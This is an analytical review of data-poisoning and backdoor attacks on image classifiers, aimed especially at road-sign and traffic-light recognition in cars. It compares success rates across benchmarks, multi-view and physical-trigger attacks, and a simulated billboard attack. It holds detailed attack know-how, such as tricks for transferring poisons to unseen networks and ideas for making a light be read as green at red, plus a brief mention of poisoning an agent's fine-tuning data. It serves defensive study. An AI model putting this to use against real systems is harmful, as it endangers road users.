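Ordinary data augmentation, such as cropping and mirroring, is a weak defence against an attacker who expects it. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and ε = 16/255, the attack always succeeded when the victim trained without cropping or mirroring. Its success rate fell to 32.5% when the victim used both, but rose to 91.25% when the attacker had also randomly cropped, shifted and mirrored the poisoned images while making them.

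Geiping and colleagues then tested the objectives of other attacks within their own procedure. On ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of cases, Bullseye Polytope's objective in 3.75% and feature collision's in 1.25%. The complete *MetaPoison* method reached 42.5%. On a shallow six-layer network, with ε doubled to 32/255, Bullseye Polytope reached 78.75% and feature collision 52.5%. Feature matching can evidently work without a fixed extractor, but perhaps only in simple networks.

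Gradient matching needs only the poisons and one trained network, which the attacker can download, so it scales to ImageNet, which has more than one million pictures. Making the poisons took under four hours of processor time, compared with an estimated 500 days for *MetaPoison*. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch classified the target as the attacker intended 80% of the time when 0.05% of the pictures were altered by at most 8/255.

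The test on Google Cloud AutoML was less convincing. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a copy of ImageNet poisoned for a single target image and trained five models on it. All five models had the intended class among their top five predictions, but only one ranked it first. The poisons also used a perturbation limit of ε = 32/255, four times the common limit.

### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues suspected that the published success rates depended heavily on how each team set up its tests. They reproduced four attacks under conditions close to the original ones, then changed one condition at a time. Each figure is an average over about 100 trials, generally with randomly chosen targets and classes.

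The attacks included feature collision, Convex Polytope and two backdoors whose poisoned images are correctly labeled. In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker adds noise that makes the base image hard to classify and then adds a small patch, so that the network relies on the patch. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, the poisoned images show no patch, but their features match those of images that have one.

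| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original test | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Normalisation, augmentation and SGD | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| ε = 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Separate pretraining data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Unseen architecture | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |
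| Mirrored target | 7% | 40% | not tested | not tested |

Two entries in the table only repeat the original tests. Convex Polytope was originally tested on a ResNet-18, and the clean-label backdoor on an architecture other than the attacker's. The success rates of the other three attacks fell below 20% on an unseen architecture.

The augmentation row combines three changes. Schwarzschild and colleagues rescaled the pixel values, added random crops and mirror images, and replaced the optimiser Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler rule for turning gradients into weight changes. The figure for Convex Polytope fell steeply from 88%, to 19% according to the paper's main text or 12% according to its appendix.

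They conclude that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. Their figures support this only for Convex Polytope. With Adam and the other two changes, Convex Polytope succeeded in 37% of trials, so switching to SGD lowered its success rate a good deal further. Feature collision succeeded in 42% of trials with Adam and 51% with SGD. The difference runs against their conclusion, but it could be chance.

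Augmentation also made the victim networks more accurate. The AlexNet networks in the original feature collision test were only 74% accurate, but reached 86% with augmentation and SGD. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 87% to 95%. Some of the early attacks therefore succeeded against weak networks that few developers would use. Developers of sign classifiers can crop the pictures but should not mirror them freely, because mirroring turns a "keep left" sign into a "keep right" sign.

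Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target because they had no second photograph of the objects in CIFAR-10. They regard this as a lenient substitute for one and conclude that attacks on a single picture pose less of a threat to physical objects than earlier papers suggested. But the networks in this test had trained without mirrored pictures, so a mirror image may have been a bigger change for them than a photograph from a slightly different angle. The 7% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for a moving camera.

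The choice of classes mattered less in their data than they say. Feature collision succeeded in 80% of trials with its original pair, frogs as bases and airplanes as targets, and in 92% with random pairs. For Convex Polytope, the figures were 83% and 88%, a difference small enough to be chance. These results suggest that neither attack was originally tested on an unusually easy pair. Xu and colleagues found larger differences with gradient matching. On average, ships were misclassified in 67% of attacks when the intended class was the hardest and in 93% when it was the easiest. For cats, the range was only 92% to 99%.

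### Six attacks under the same rules

The benchmark fixes all these conditions. No pixel may change by more than 8/255, and every attack uses the same targets and base images, chosen at random with a fixed seed. In the fine-tuning test, the feature extractor trains on CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes, and is then frozen. A new last layer trains on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, including 25 poisons. The attacker knows one ResNet-18. Schwarzschild and colleagues test the poisons on that network and on two architectures the attacker has not seen, VGG11 and MobileNetV2.

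TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs. In the fine-tuning test, the feature extractor learns the first 100 classes and the last layer learns the other 100, using data that includes 250 poisoned images. When the whole model is trained from scratch, the attacker may alter 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 or 250 of the 100,000 in TinyImageNet. The table includes Witches' Brew, the gradient-matching attack, only for training from scratch because its designers had not proposed it for fine-tuning.

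| Attack | CIFAR-10, known extractor | CIFAR-10, unseen extractor | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known extractor | TinyImageNet, unseen extractor | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |
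| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

Small differences in this table mean little. In the column for unseen extractors on CIFAR-10, every figure is between 6.5% and 9.5%, and the standard error on Bullseye Polytope's 8.5% is about two percentage points. The appendix gives lower figures than the main text for most attacks on CIFAR-10, for example 16% rather than 22% for feature collision on a known extractor. Bullseye Polytope's figures are the same in both.

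Some of the lowest success rates may not be due to poisoning. After fine-tuning on 2,500 images, the victim models were only 75–80% accurate. If their errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they would assign a random target to the intended class about 2.5% of the time without any attack. Their low accuracy also makes them a poor match for sign classifiers, which usually exceed 96% accuracy.

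The 26% for Witches' Brew is the average of 45% on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11, all with poisons made on ResNet-18. Geiping and colleagues ran the same test and also got 45% on ResNet-18 and 8% on VGG11, but 36% on MobileNetV2. When they made the poisons on six networks, two of each architecture, success on VGG11 rose to 35% and the average to 40.67%. In that test, the victim always used one of the architectures the poisons were made on.

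Bullseye Polytope's 44% success rate on TinyImageNet is surprising for a method designed around a fixed feature extractor. The test had only 25 trials, so Bullseye Polytope succeeded 11 times and Witches' Brew, at 32%, succeeded 8 times. That difference is too small to rank the two attacks, but the gap between Bullseye Polytope's 44% and its 2.3% on CIFAR-10 is too large to be chance. One likely reason is that attacker and victim both used VGG16 on TinyImageNet, whereas the CIFAR-10 poisons came from a ResNet-18. VGG16 is also a plainer design than ResNet-18, and Geiping and colleagues had seen Bullseye Polytope succeed against a plain network trained from scratch and fail against a ResNet.

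### Why Bullseye Polytope did so much worse on unseen networks

Aghakhani and colleagues reported a 47.25% success rate for the same attack when it had to transfer to networks whose weights the attacker did not know. In both tests, the poisons made up 1% of the training data and 10% of the intended class, so their number does not explain the fall to 8.5%.

The smaller ε and the random choice of classes explain some of the drop. Judging by Aghakhani and colleagues' own tests of both, about 32% should remain if the two effects multiply.

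Separate training data for the extractor is a weaker explanation than it seems. The attack still reached 85% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knew the extractor, and Convex Polytope improved from 88% to 100% when Schwarzschild and colleagues separated the two datasets. Features learned from CIFAR-100 probably separate the ten new classes less clearly, which helps an attacker who can see those features.

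The remaining difference is mainly in the attacker's knowledge of the network. Aghakhani and colleagues had 18 substitute networks, which covered the architectures of most of their victims, whereas the benchmark allows one network and tests on two others. Schwarzschild and colleagues tried several substitutes with the two older attacks, but not with Bullseye Polytope. With 100 poisons and no knowledge of the victim's network, using several substitutes raised the success rate from 5% to 33% for feature collision and from 2.5% to 28% for Convex Polytope.

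The 8.5% figure therefore applies to an attacker who has only one substitute network, of the wrong architecture. A company should not treat it as the most an outsider could achieve, because training several small networks takes little compute.

### What one per cent means

Papers usually report the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept this share at 1% and changed the size of the dataset. When it grew from 500 images (5 poisons) to 50,000 (500 poisons), Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. A comparison at 1% could therefore favour either attack, depending on the size of the dataset.

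The reversal fits how the attacks work. In a larger dataset, Convex Polytope's poisons compete with more genuine pictures near the target. The backdoor works only if a network that starts from random values learns to recognise a patch, which requires enough examples. Each attack had run in its own original set-up, so Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the experiment under the benchmark's rules for fine-tuning. Convex Polytope's success rate again fell, from 33% with 25 poisons to 4% with 500, while feature collision showed no clear trend.

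The poisoned share of the class also matters. Suppose a carmaker has 200 pictures of a new sign in a collection of 50,000. An attacker who alters 20 of them controls a tenth of the class but only 0.04% of the data. In the benchmark's fine-tuning test on CIFAR-10, the 25 poisons are also a tenth of their class, which Schwarzschild and colleagues consider a large budget in practice. With 250 poisons, every picture of the intended class is a poison, and feature collision on a known extractor succeeds in 93% of trials, compared with 22% for 25 poisons.

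To see how much training data an outsider might control, they searched Google Images for the ten class names of CIFAR-10. The most common source website supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results, depending on the class, so one website could supply a tenth of the images for some classes. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, a tenth of one class would be 0.01% of the images.

An attacker may be able to get around the limit of a single class by spreading poisons over several. In one *MetaPoison* experiment, the researchers altered 10% of the CIFAR-10 data, spread over all ten classes, and the model gave the target bird the class they wanted in 40–50% of cases on average.

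Most of these experiments also let the attacker replace clean pictures with altered ones, but someone who uploads new photographs leaves the clean ones in place. Xu and colleagues point out that replacement makes the attack notably easier, since less clean data remains to counteract the poisons.

### Retests in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, Han and colleagues followed the benchmark's protocol, with 20 trials per setting and 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, and found higher success rates when the attacker knows the victim's architecture. At ε = 8/255, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in every trial on a known, frozen extractor, compared with 85% in the benchmark. Gradient matching succeeded in 75% of trials against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, compared with 45% in the benchmark, and in every trial at ε = 22/255. Twenty trials leave a wide margin of error, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of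 30 points. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 30% of trials against models trained from scratch, which is compatible with the benchmark's 44%.

Xu and colleagues ran far more attacks, applying gradient matching to 100 pictures of airplanes with each of the nine possible wrong classes. They trained eight networks for each combination of picture and wrong class. The average success rate was 78.94%, but the rate varied widely between combinations. The attack succeeded all eight times in 58.67% of them and less than 40% of the time in 17.44%.

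These networks trained for 40 passes, compared with 200 in the benchmark, and classified only about 83% of clean cat pictures correctly. Their lower accuracy may account for part of the higher average. In a related experiment on 1,000 targets, Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations because the clean model already gave the wrong class that the attacker wanted.

The experiments on pictures of dogs also varied the number of poisons. With 1% of the data poisoned, nearly every attack succeeded, whether or not clean models easily recognised the target. With 0.1%, the success rate fell to 26% for easily recognised dogs and 66% for the others. An attacker with few poisons therefore depends much more on finding a vulnerable target.

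Backdoors with correct labels have improved the most. The two in the benchmark succeeded less than 3% of the time when the victim trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Han and colleagues tested four newer versions, also with 1% of the data poisoned, and the trained models assigned the attacker's class to between 90% and 94% of test pictures with the trigger. One of these attacks, Narcissus, doesn't require the attacker to know the victim's training set. The comparison is inexact because the newer attacks used their designers' settings rather than the benchmark's limits on patch and pixel changes.

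There is little new evidence on how targeted poisons perform against unseen architectures. Han and colleagues attacked only architectures that the attacker knew. Xu and colleagues also assumed full knowledge of the training set-up, partly because the benchmark had shown a severe drop in attack success without it. The public leaderboard that Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues set up for later attacks lists only the original six. It lists feature collision at 32% on unseen TinyImageNet extractors, but their paper gives 2% in two places, so 32% is probably a typing error.

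## From one photograph to a physical object

A car approaching a junction photographs the stop sign many times, from different distances and angles and in changing light. The targeted attacks in the earlier experiments aim at a single stored picture, and even a simple change to that picture can defeat them. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target, feature collision succeeded in only 7% of trials. To get a physical sign misread, an attacker needs poisons that work on photographs taken after the poisons are made.

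### Averaging the views of a car

*MetaPoison* took an early step in this direction with a side experiment that aimed its poisons at more than ten altered copies of one target picture at once. Success rates above 10% were possible for attacks on small groups like this. Attempts to make the model worse at everything raised its error rate by only a few percentage points, probably because the poisons then had to work on too many pictures. Altered copies of one photograph still vary less than new photographs of the same object.

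Aghakhani and colleagues used real photographs. They replaced the single target's features in Bullseye Polytope with the average features of n photographs t_1, …, t_n of the same object, so that the poisons have to satisfy, as nearly as possible,

(1/k) Σ_j f_i(x_j) = (1/n) Σ_m f_i(t_m)

in every substitute network i. The number of poisons, k, does not have to grow with the number of photographs.

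The geometry of the polytope attacks explains why the average is a sensible thing to aim at. For a fixed last layer, the lead d(z) of the intended class over another class is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The lead at the average of several views therefore equals the average of their leads:

d((1/n) Σ_m f(t_m)) = (1/n) Σ_m d(f(t_m)).

If the poisons surround the average of the views' features and the last layer fits them, the intended class has a higher average score than the true class across the views. Suppose the score for "frog" minus the score for "car" is 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and −1 on five views of a car. The average difference is 0.8, and "frog" scores higher than "car" on four of the five views. A new view from an angle between two of the old ones probably has features between theirs, so the model is likely to make the same error on it. But an error isn't guaranteed on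 a view whose features are far from the average.

The test used the Multi-View Car dataset, which contains photographs of 20 cars, taken every three to four degrees through a full turn. Aghakhani and colleagues shrank the images from 376 × 250 pixels to 32 × 32 to suit networks trained on CIFAR-10. When these networks misclassified a car, they most often labelled it a ship. The researchers therefore chose "frog" as the intended class, and they kept only the 14 cars that the networks classified correctly more than 90% of the time. Both choices make the attack harder.

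They photographed the target at equal angular intervals, 72 degrees apart for five views, and tested the attack on angles they had not used. With last-layer fine-tuning and five poisons, five views gave a success rate of 49.56%, over 16 percentage points higher than a single view. With the same five views, the attack's success rate was also 14 points higher than Convex Polytope's, and it ran 59 times faster.

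A poison made for one photograph of a car worked on about a third of the other angles, so the earlier attacks were somewhat less tied to one picture than the mirrored-target test suggests. With end-to-end fine-tuning, a single-view poison worked on 51% of the other angles, compared with 34% for Convex Polytope. The version with three dropout draws gained another 12 points from additional views. The end-to-end result may be better because the attack matches the target at several depths of the network, and the shapes that early layers detect may change less from one angle to the next.

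A road sign would be an easier target than a car in one respect, because drivers see only its front. But the car test varied the angle and not the distance, and distance changes how sharp a sign looks and how many pixels it fills. The poisons also had a generous limit of ε = 0.1. At a success rate near 50%, a driving system would still read the same object correctly many times, and if it compares frames, it could use those readings to overrule the wrong ones.

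### Poisons for a whole group of pictures

When a developer trains from scratch, the attacker has no fixed features to average. In *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?*, Chen, Dutta and colleagues (2024) adapted gradient matching to this case. Their attacker knows some pictures from a group, such as photographs of one car, and wants the model to misclassify other pictures from the same group. Their motivating example is a stop sign seen at different distances and angles and against different backgrounds. Their experiments varied the viewpoint of cars and the individual birds within a species, but did not test distance or background separately.

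Write g_t for the average gradient that the known target pictures would produce under the wrong label, and g_p for the average gradient of the poisons. Witches' Brew aligns only the directions of the two. Chen and colleagues found that matching the gradients' actual values worked better for groups of targets, so they combined the two measures and minimised

‖g_p − g_t‖² × (1 − cos(g_p, g_t)).

Because the two factors are multiplied, cutting either by a tenth cuts the whole expression by a tenth, whatever their relative size, so the attacker doesn't have to decide how to weight them. In theory, the expression also reaches zero when the gradients point in exactly the same direction even if their lengths differ, but gradients over millions of weights will hardly ever align perfectly. During the 250 rounds of optimisation, the attacker retrains the substitute network on the current poisons four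 times, so that the gradients come from a model that has already learned from poisoned data.

The victim networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the pictures altered by at most 16/255, and the attacker knew their architecture. Each figure in the table comes from ten randomly chosen targets, with eight networks trained for each. The column for averaged features shows results for the multi-view objective of Aghakhani and colleagues.

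| Target and victim network | Averaged features | Gradient direction | Gradient distance | Direction and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, five-layer ConvNet | 47.75% | 30.38% | 75.43% | 76.48% |
| Car, VGG11 | 15.40% | 75.15% | 77.30% | 84.44% |
| Car, ResNet-18 | 28.00% | 82.40% | 87.29% | 90.13% |
| Car, MobileNetV2 | 45.93% | 67.03% | 68.09% | 81.87% |
| Bird species, five-layer ConvNet | 23.83% | 14.47% | 48.46% | 50.70% |
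| Bird species, VGG11 | 19.14% | 47.45% | 58.27% | 61.72% |
| Bird species, ResNet-18 | 15.20% | 59.94% | 65.86% | 71.24% |
| Bird species, MobileNetV2 | 38.24% | 37.47% | 64.20% | 65.26% |

Unpoisoned networks assigned the attacker's intended class to at most about 1% of these pictures. The poisons lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, so an ordinary test would not reveal the attack.

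Chen and colleagues report an average gain of 20.95 points over gradient direction alone. Almost half of it comes from the small ConvNet, where gradient direction did badly; the gain averages about 14 points on the other three networks. The distance measure alone accounts for about 16 of the 21 points, and combining it with direction adds the rest. Each figure is based on only ten targets, so this added advantage is uncertain in any single row, though it appears in all eight.

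For a single target picture, the distance measure has the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues ran the benchmark's test on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and poisons made on one ResNet-18. On average, distance alone succeeded in 18.67% of trials, direction alone in 29.67% and the combination in 38%. Retraining the substitute, which helped with groups, lowered the combination's success rate to 23.67%. A method tuned on one stored picture, even one the benchmark ranks highly, may therefore not be the best for a physical object.

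Bird species were harder to target than cars, as one would expect when the pictures show different animals. An even looser grouping was harder still. Chen and colleagues divided each CIFAR-10 class into 50 clusters of pictures with similar features, made poisons from the training pictures in a cluster, and tested them on unseen pictures from the same cluster. The best method succeeded in 29.34% of cases, so the attack seems to need targets that closely resemble each other.

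The choice of substitute network strongly affected how well the poisons transferred. Poisons made on VGG11 caused ResNet-18 to misread the cars in 80.17% of cases, MobileNetV2 in 74.42%, and LeViT-384, which combines convolutional layers with the attention layers of a transformer, in 61.09%. They still succeeded 41.03% of the time on a Swin transformer, which has a single convolutional layer. Poisons made on ResNet-18 succeeded only 17.18% of the time on VGG11 and 10.10% on LeViT-384. *MetaPoison* reports the opposite pattern, with ResNet20 a better substitute than VGG13. The results also suggest that the benchmark, by giving the attacker a ResNet-18, may have understated how well poisons transfer to unseen networks.

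The attack has clear weaknesses. It needed changes of at least 8/255 to work acceptably. Its success rate on ResNet-18 fell from 90.13% to 33.57% when the attacker expected cropping and mirroring but the victim used neither. Reducing the training pictures to two bits per colour cut the success rate to 2.48%, and JPEG compression at quality 10 cut it to almost nothing. But compression that strong also lowered the victim's accuracy by more than eight points, and few websites compress uploads that much.

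### Why a stop sign may be harder than a car

In both studies, the photographs of the target cars came from a different collection than the networks' original training images. The networks had been trained on images of cars, but on no other photographs of these cars. A sign classifier's training data, by contrast, contains many stop signs, which authorities design to look alike. In a crop of 32 × 32 pixels, stop signs from different junctions may be almost indistinguishable.

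This probably leaves the attacker with a dilemma. Most of Bullseye Polytope's failures were caused by genuine pictures close to the target, and a clean, ordinary stop sign would have many of these. If the poisons outweighed them, the model would start misreading stop signs in general, and the developer would notice. A faded, tilted or vandalised sign would be a better target, but the attacker may not find one at the right junction. A trigger avoids the dilemma by making the chosen sign look different from the others.

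### A tennis ball that appears in no training picture

Most experiments with physical triggers have relied on false labels, as *BadNets* did with its Post-it on a stop sign. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports that its clean-label backdoor also works with a physical trigger, but that trigger is a conspicuous patch designed by a computer.

*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) starts from an everyday object instead. In one test, the attacker wants the model to classify a cat as a koala whenever a tennis ball is in the picture. An attacker who controlled the labels would photograph cats with tennis balls and add the photographs to the training set as "koala". Here, the attacker takes such photographs but keeps them out of the training set. The attacker uses them to work out how training on the mislabelled pictures would change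 a network, then alters genuine koala pictures until training on those has nearly the same effect. The model learns to respond to the ball even though the training set contains no tennis balls and its koalas are correctly labelled.

The researchers tried three ways of measuring "nearly the same effect".

- Feature matching makes the average features of the altered koalas equal to those of the cats with tennis balls. This is the formula that Aghakhani and colleagues used for several views of a car, with photographs of the cats in place of the views.
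- Gradient matching aligns the direction in which the altered koalas push the network's weights with the direction in which the mislabelled cats would push them, as in Witches' Brew.
- Parameter matching trains a copy of the network for several steps on the mislabelled cats, then adjusts the koalas so that one training step on them brings the weights close to the same values.

The alterations contain traces of the trigger object. When Dao and colleagues amplified them, the outline of the sunglasses appeared in pictures made for a sunglasses trigger, and several shapes like tennis balls appeared in a koala picture. Without amplification, at a limit of ε = 16/255, these shapes are faint.

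To test the attack, Dao and colleagues took 9,790 pictures of ten volunteers posing with seven objects, including sunglasses and a fake beard. The clean face dataset, which also included public photographs of 90 other people, had 12,675 pictures. The animal dataset had 14,081 clean pictures of 46 species, plus 1,406 pictures of cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book. The victims fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on faces and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The attacker altered a tenth of the pictures in the target class, about 30 pictures and less than 0.3% of the data.

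The table shows how often the finished model assigned photographs containing the real object to the intended class. For comparison, it includes an attack that adds a similar number of the photographs themselves under the false label.

| Object and layers trained | Mislabelled photographs | Gradient matching | Feature matching | Parameter matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses, last layer | 99.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 88.6% |
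| Sunglasses, all layers | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.3% | 65.8% |
| Tennis ball, last layer | 89.9% | 95.1% | 93.7% | 93.8% |
| Tennis ball, all layers | 73.0% | 75.3% | 59.2% | 26.9% |
| Phone, last layer | 77.9% | 87.1% | 87.7% | 84.7% |
| Phone, all layers | 56.4% | 61.5% | 32.2% | 2.2% |

Sunglasses are an easy case because they always sit in the same place on a face, at about the same size. The tennis ball and the phone could appear anywhere in the picture, so their results are a better guide to an object left near a road sign. With these two objects, the attack worked much better when training updated only the last layer, and gradient matching held up best when training updated all layers.

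Surprisingly, correctly labelled pictures did better than mislabelled photographs of the real trigger. Dao and colleagues explain that about 30 photographs cannot cover all the ways a ball or a phone may appear. Their own attack used half of all the photographs with the object, on average more than 200 per object in the animal test, to make the altered koala pictures. The comparison is therefore partly between a few photographs and many. The success rates are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested on all the photographs with the object, including the half they had used to make the poisons.

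A simpler clean-label attack succeeded at most 0.1% of the time. Dao and colleagues pasted the tennis ball or phone visibly onto pictures in the intended class, as Reif and colleagues had done with the green rectangle on 100 km/h signs. The green rectangle had worked much better when added to the same share of its class, but it never varied, and it appeared in over 300 training pictures instead of about 30.

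The number of altered pictures mattered more than the strength of the alteration. In the tennis ball tests with all layers trained and ε = 8/255, gradient matching succeeded in 12.4% of cases when the attacker altered 2.5% of the koala pictures, in 62.0% when the attacker altered 10%, and in 85.7% when the attacker altered 20%. With 10% altered, halving ε to 4/255 lowered the success rate only to 55.2%. An attacker who supplies a large share of a rare class's pictures could therefore keep the changes very small.

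Like the targeted attacks, this backdoor depends on the attacker knowing the network. Koala pictures made using ResNet-18 succeeded in 81.5% of cases on another ResNet-18 but in under 1% on MobileNetV2, VGG11 and a small vision transformer. When the attacker made the poisons using all four architectures together, the success rate was 87–94% on the three convolutional networks and 37.2% on the transformer. This test included only victims with those four architectures, so it does not show how well such poisons would work on a fifth.

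Objects other than the trigger may also activate the backdoor by accident, and so may the trigger when it is next to something other than a cat. This can happen because the attacker teaches the model to recognise a ball under many conditions rather than one exact pattern. These accidental errors could cause harm that nobody planned, but they could also expose the backdoor when a carmaker tests the model.

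Dao and colleagues tried 15 existing defences, and most had little effect. Two methods that filter the training data found some of the altered pictures but often discarded many clean ones too. One method that repairs the finished model worked well.

### What the attacker has to do at the junction

A targeted poison requires no action from the attacker when the car arrives and leaves nothing at the scene for the police to find. However, the attacker must choose the object before the developer trains the model and must have photographs of it or of very similar objects. After training, the attacker cannot move the effect to another junction or stop it. The sign must also keep looking much as it does in the photographs, so new dirt or a replacement sign could end the attack.

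With a physical backdoor, the attacker can choose any suitable sign after the model is in use, but must visit the scene to apply the trigger. *FIGhost* (2025), which describes a traffic-sign backdoor triggered by fluorescent ink, points out that an ordinary sticker or traffic cone affects every vehicle that passes, and that the attacker risks discovery when removing it. Ink that shows only under suitable light would let the attacker decide when the trigger is present. Other researchers have proposed laser dots, which need no contact with the sign.

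None of the three ways of reaching a physical object has been tested on road signs. Aghakhani and colleagues tested theirs on cars, Chen and colleagues on cars and birds, and Dao and colleagues on faces and cats. The backdoors tested on real signs had advantages an outsider might not have. The Post-it and yellow sticker backdoors used false labels, and the most effective versions of the green rectangle used over a thousand altered training pictures. The multi-view attacks would be easy to try on signs. A researcher could make the poisons from five of the 30 pictures in a GTSRB track and test on the other 25. This would add changes in distance and sharpness, which the pictures of rotating cars lack.

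Work on other parts of a car's perception has gone further. *Mirage* (2026) presents a clean-label backdoor, in which the poisoned training examples have correct labels, against lidar object detectors. It cites earlier demonstrations of physical and clean-label backdoors on camera systems that classify traffic lights and detect lanes.

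## A traffic-light classifier retrained in a manipulated town

Someone who controls what stands beside the road can poison a classifier without access to its training data. *Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy et al., 2020) simulates such an attack on a car that learns to read traffic lights. The car's camera takes the training pictures, nobody edits them, and the annotators label every light correctly. The attacker only chooses what some billboards near the lights display.

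The billboard is a large object that anyone looking at the picture can see, unlike the faint pixel changes of feature collision and gradient matching, so a perturbation budget does not apply to it. It also survives compression and resizing, which can destroy a faint pattern. The attack goes unnoticed because billboards are common beside roads, and an annotator recording the colour of a light has no reason to record the advertisement next to it.

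### Two towns and 37 traffic lights

Patel and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in one simulated town to sort traffic lights into three classes. It was 99.57% accurate there but only 65.51% accurate in a second town. Retraining on pictures from the second town raised its accuracy there to 98.25%. A developer would therefore have good reason to retrain, and the attacker exploits this.

While the car collected pictures in the second town, each billboard showed an image that matched the current colour of its light (the bait). After the retraining, the billboards showed images that did not match (the switch). The lights themselves were not altered. The table shows the retrained network's accuracy after the switch.

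| Lights with a billboard, out of 37 | Share of lights | Accuracy after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 77% |
| 5 | 14% | 69% |
| 9 | 24% | 64% |
| 18 | 49% | 62% |
| 37 | 100% | 33.89% |

The first three lights cost the network 21 percentage points, and the next fifteen together only another 15. An attacker who can't cover the whole town therefore gains little from going beyond a handful of junctions. With nine or 18 lights poisoned, the network did slightly worse than the original had done before any retraining, and with all 37 it did far worse, so in these cases the car would have been better off learning nothing in the new town. (This assumes that the original network would have ignored the billboards.)

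With every light poisoned, the network was probably not guessing, although its accuracy of 33.89% is close to what random guessing would give with three equally common classes. If it had relied on the billboards alone, it would have been wrong almost every time, so it must still have used some information from the lights.

### How the network comes to rely on the billboard

The attack works through a spurious correlation, a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. A simplified classifier with two inputs shows how training picks one up. Let ℓ be +1 for a red light and −1 for a green one, and let m be +1 for the "red" billboard image, −1 for the "green" one and 0 where there is no billboard. Suppose the billboard is twice as prominent in the picture as the light. The score is

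s = uℓ + 2vm,

and the classifier answers "red" if s is positive. It arrives from the first town with u = 1 and v = 0, so it pays some attention to lights and none to billboards.

If every light in the new town has a matching billboard, then m = ℓ in every training picture. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its input, so v grows twice as fast as u, and the billboard's contribution, 2v, grows four times as fast as u. Suppose training continues until a red light scores 5. By then u has risen to 1.8 and 2v to 3.2. After the switch, a red light beside the "green" image scores 1.8 − 3.2 = −1.4, and the classifier calls it green. Without a billboard, the light would score 1.8 and the classifier would still call it red.

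In this model, a mismatched billboard has the same effect beside a light that had no billboard during training, or in a new position, provided the network still recognises the image. The error also doesn't require a change in the feature extractor, since u and v could both be weights in the last layer. Freezing the earlier layers helps only if they discard information about the billboard before it reaches the last layer.

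Lights without billboards weaken the attack, because the classifier can get them right only by increasing u. If half the lights have billboards and training continues until the others also score 5, 2v reaches only about 2.7. The switch then lowers the score to 2.3, which is still correct. This helps explain why accuracy dropped so much further when Patel and colleagues poisoned all 37 lights instead of 18. But the simple model predicts no errors with 18 poisoned lights, whereas the real network's accuracy was 62%. A deep network can learn to use the billboard where there is one and the light elsewhere, because it isn't limited to one fixed weight per cue. That would make partial coverage far more harmful than the simple model predicts.

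The fault lies in how often two things occur together across the whole dataset, not in any single picture, so checking the labels can't reveal it. An inspector who compared each picture with its label would find a red light marked "red", and a second annotator would agree. Comparing the stored files with the camera's originals would not help either, because they are identical. A test on held-out pictures from the same collection drive would even be reassuring, because the billboards match there too and a red light scores 5.

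### What the simulation leaves open

*Bait and Switch* is a short paper accepted at NeurIPS's 2020 *Workshop on Dataset Curation and Security*, which limited submissions to four pages plus references. All of its results come from a simulator. Real streets have far more varied backgrounds, and a billboard might be out of frame, in glare or behind a lorry. A car that crops each light from the frame before classifying it, as many sign-recognition systems do with signs, may never pass the billboard to the classifier.

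The attack is also hard to time. The displays must change in step with the lights for as long as the car gathers data, and the attacker must know when that period ends. If the displays stop matching the lights too early, mismatched pictures enter the training set and teach the network to ignore the billboards. However, the attack does not require a substitute network, as the attacks on unseen models did.

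The reported damage is a general loss of accuracy, which does not distinguish between types of error. For a car, reading a red light as green is much more dangerous than reading a green light as red. An attacker could presumably aim for the dangerous error by showing the "green" image only at red lights. The result would be close to a backdoor, with the billboard as its trigger. Unlike the makers of earlier physical backdoors, however, the attacker would not alter or mislabel any training pictures.

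*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), a review of attacks on self-driving systems, reports no known incidents of poisoning. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes poisoning in another field, where an attacker plants triggers in a software agent's environment so that recordings of the agent's behaviour later poison another model's fine-tuning data.

### One bad stage in a long education

A car company retrains its models repeatedly, and continual learning research studies models that learn from one batch of data after another. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) ran the later experiment closest in mechanism to the billboards, in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*. They split CIFAR-10 into five stages of two classes each and poisoned only the third. Their attacker knows nothing about the model or the other stages,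 and applies an ordinary image corruption, such as blur, without changing any labels.

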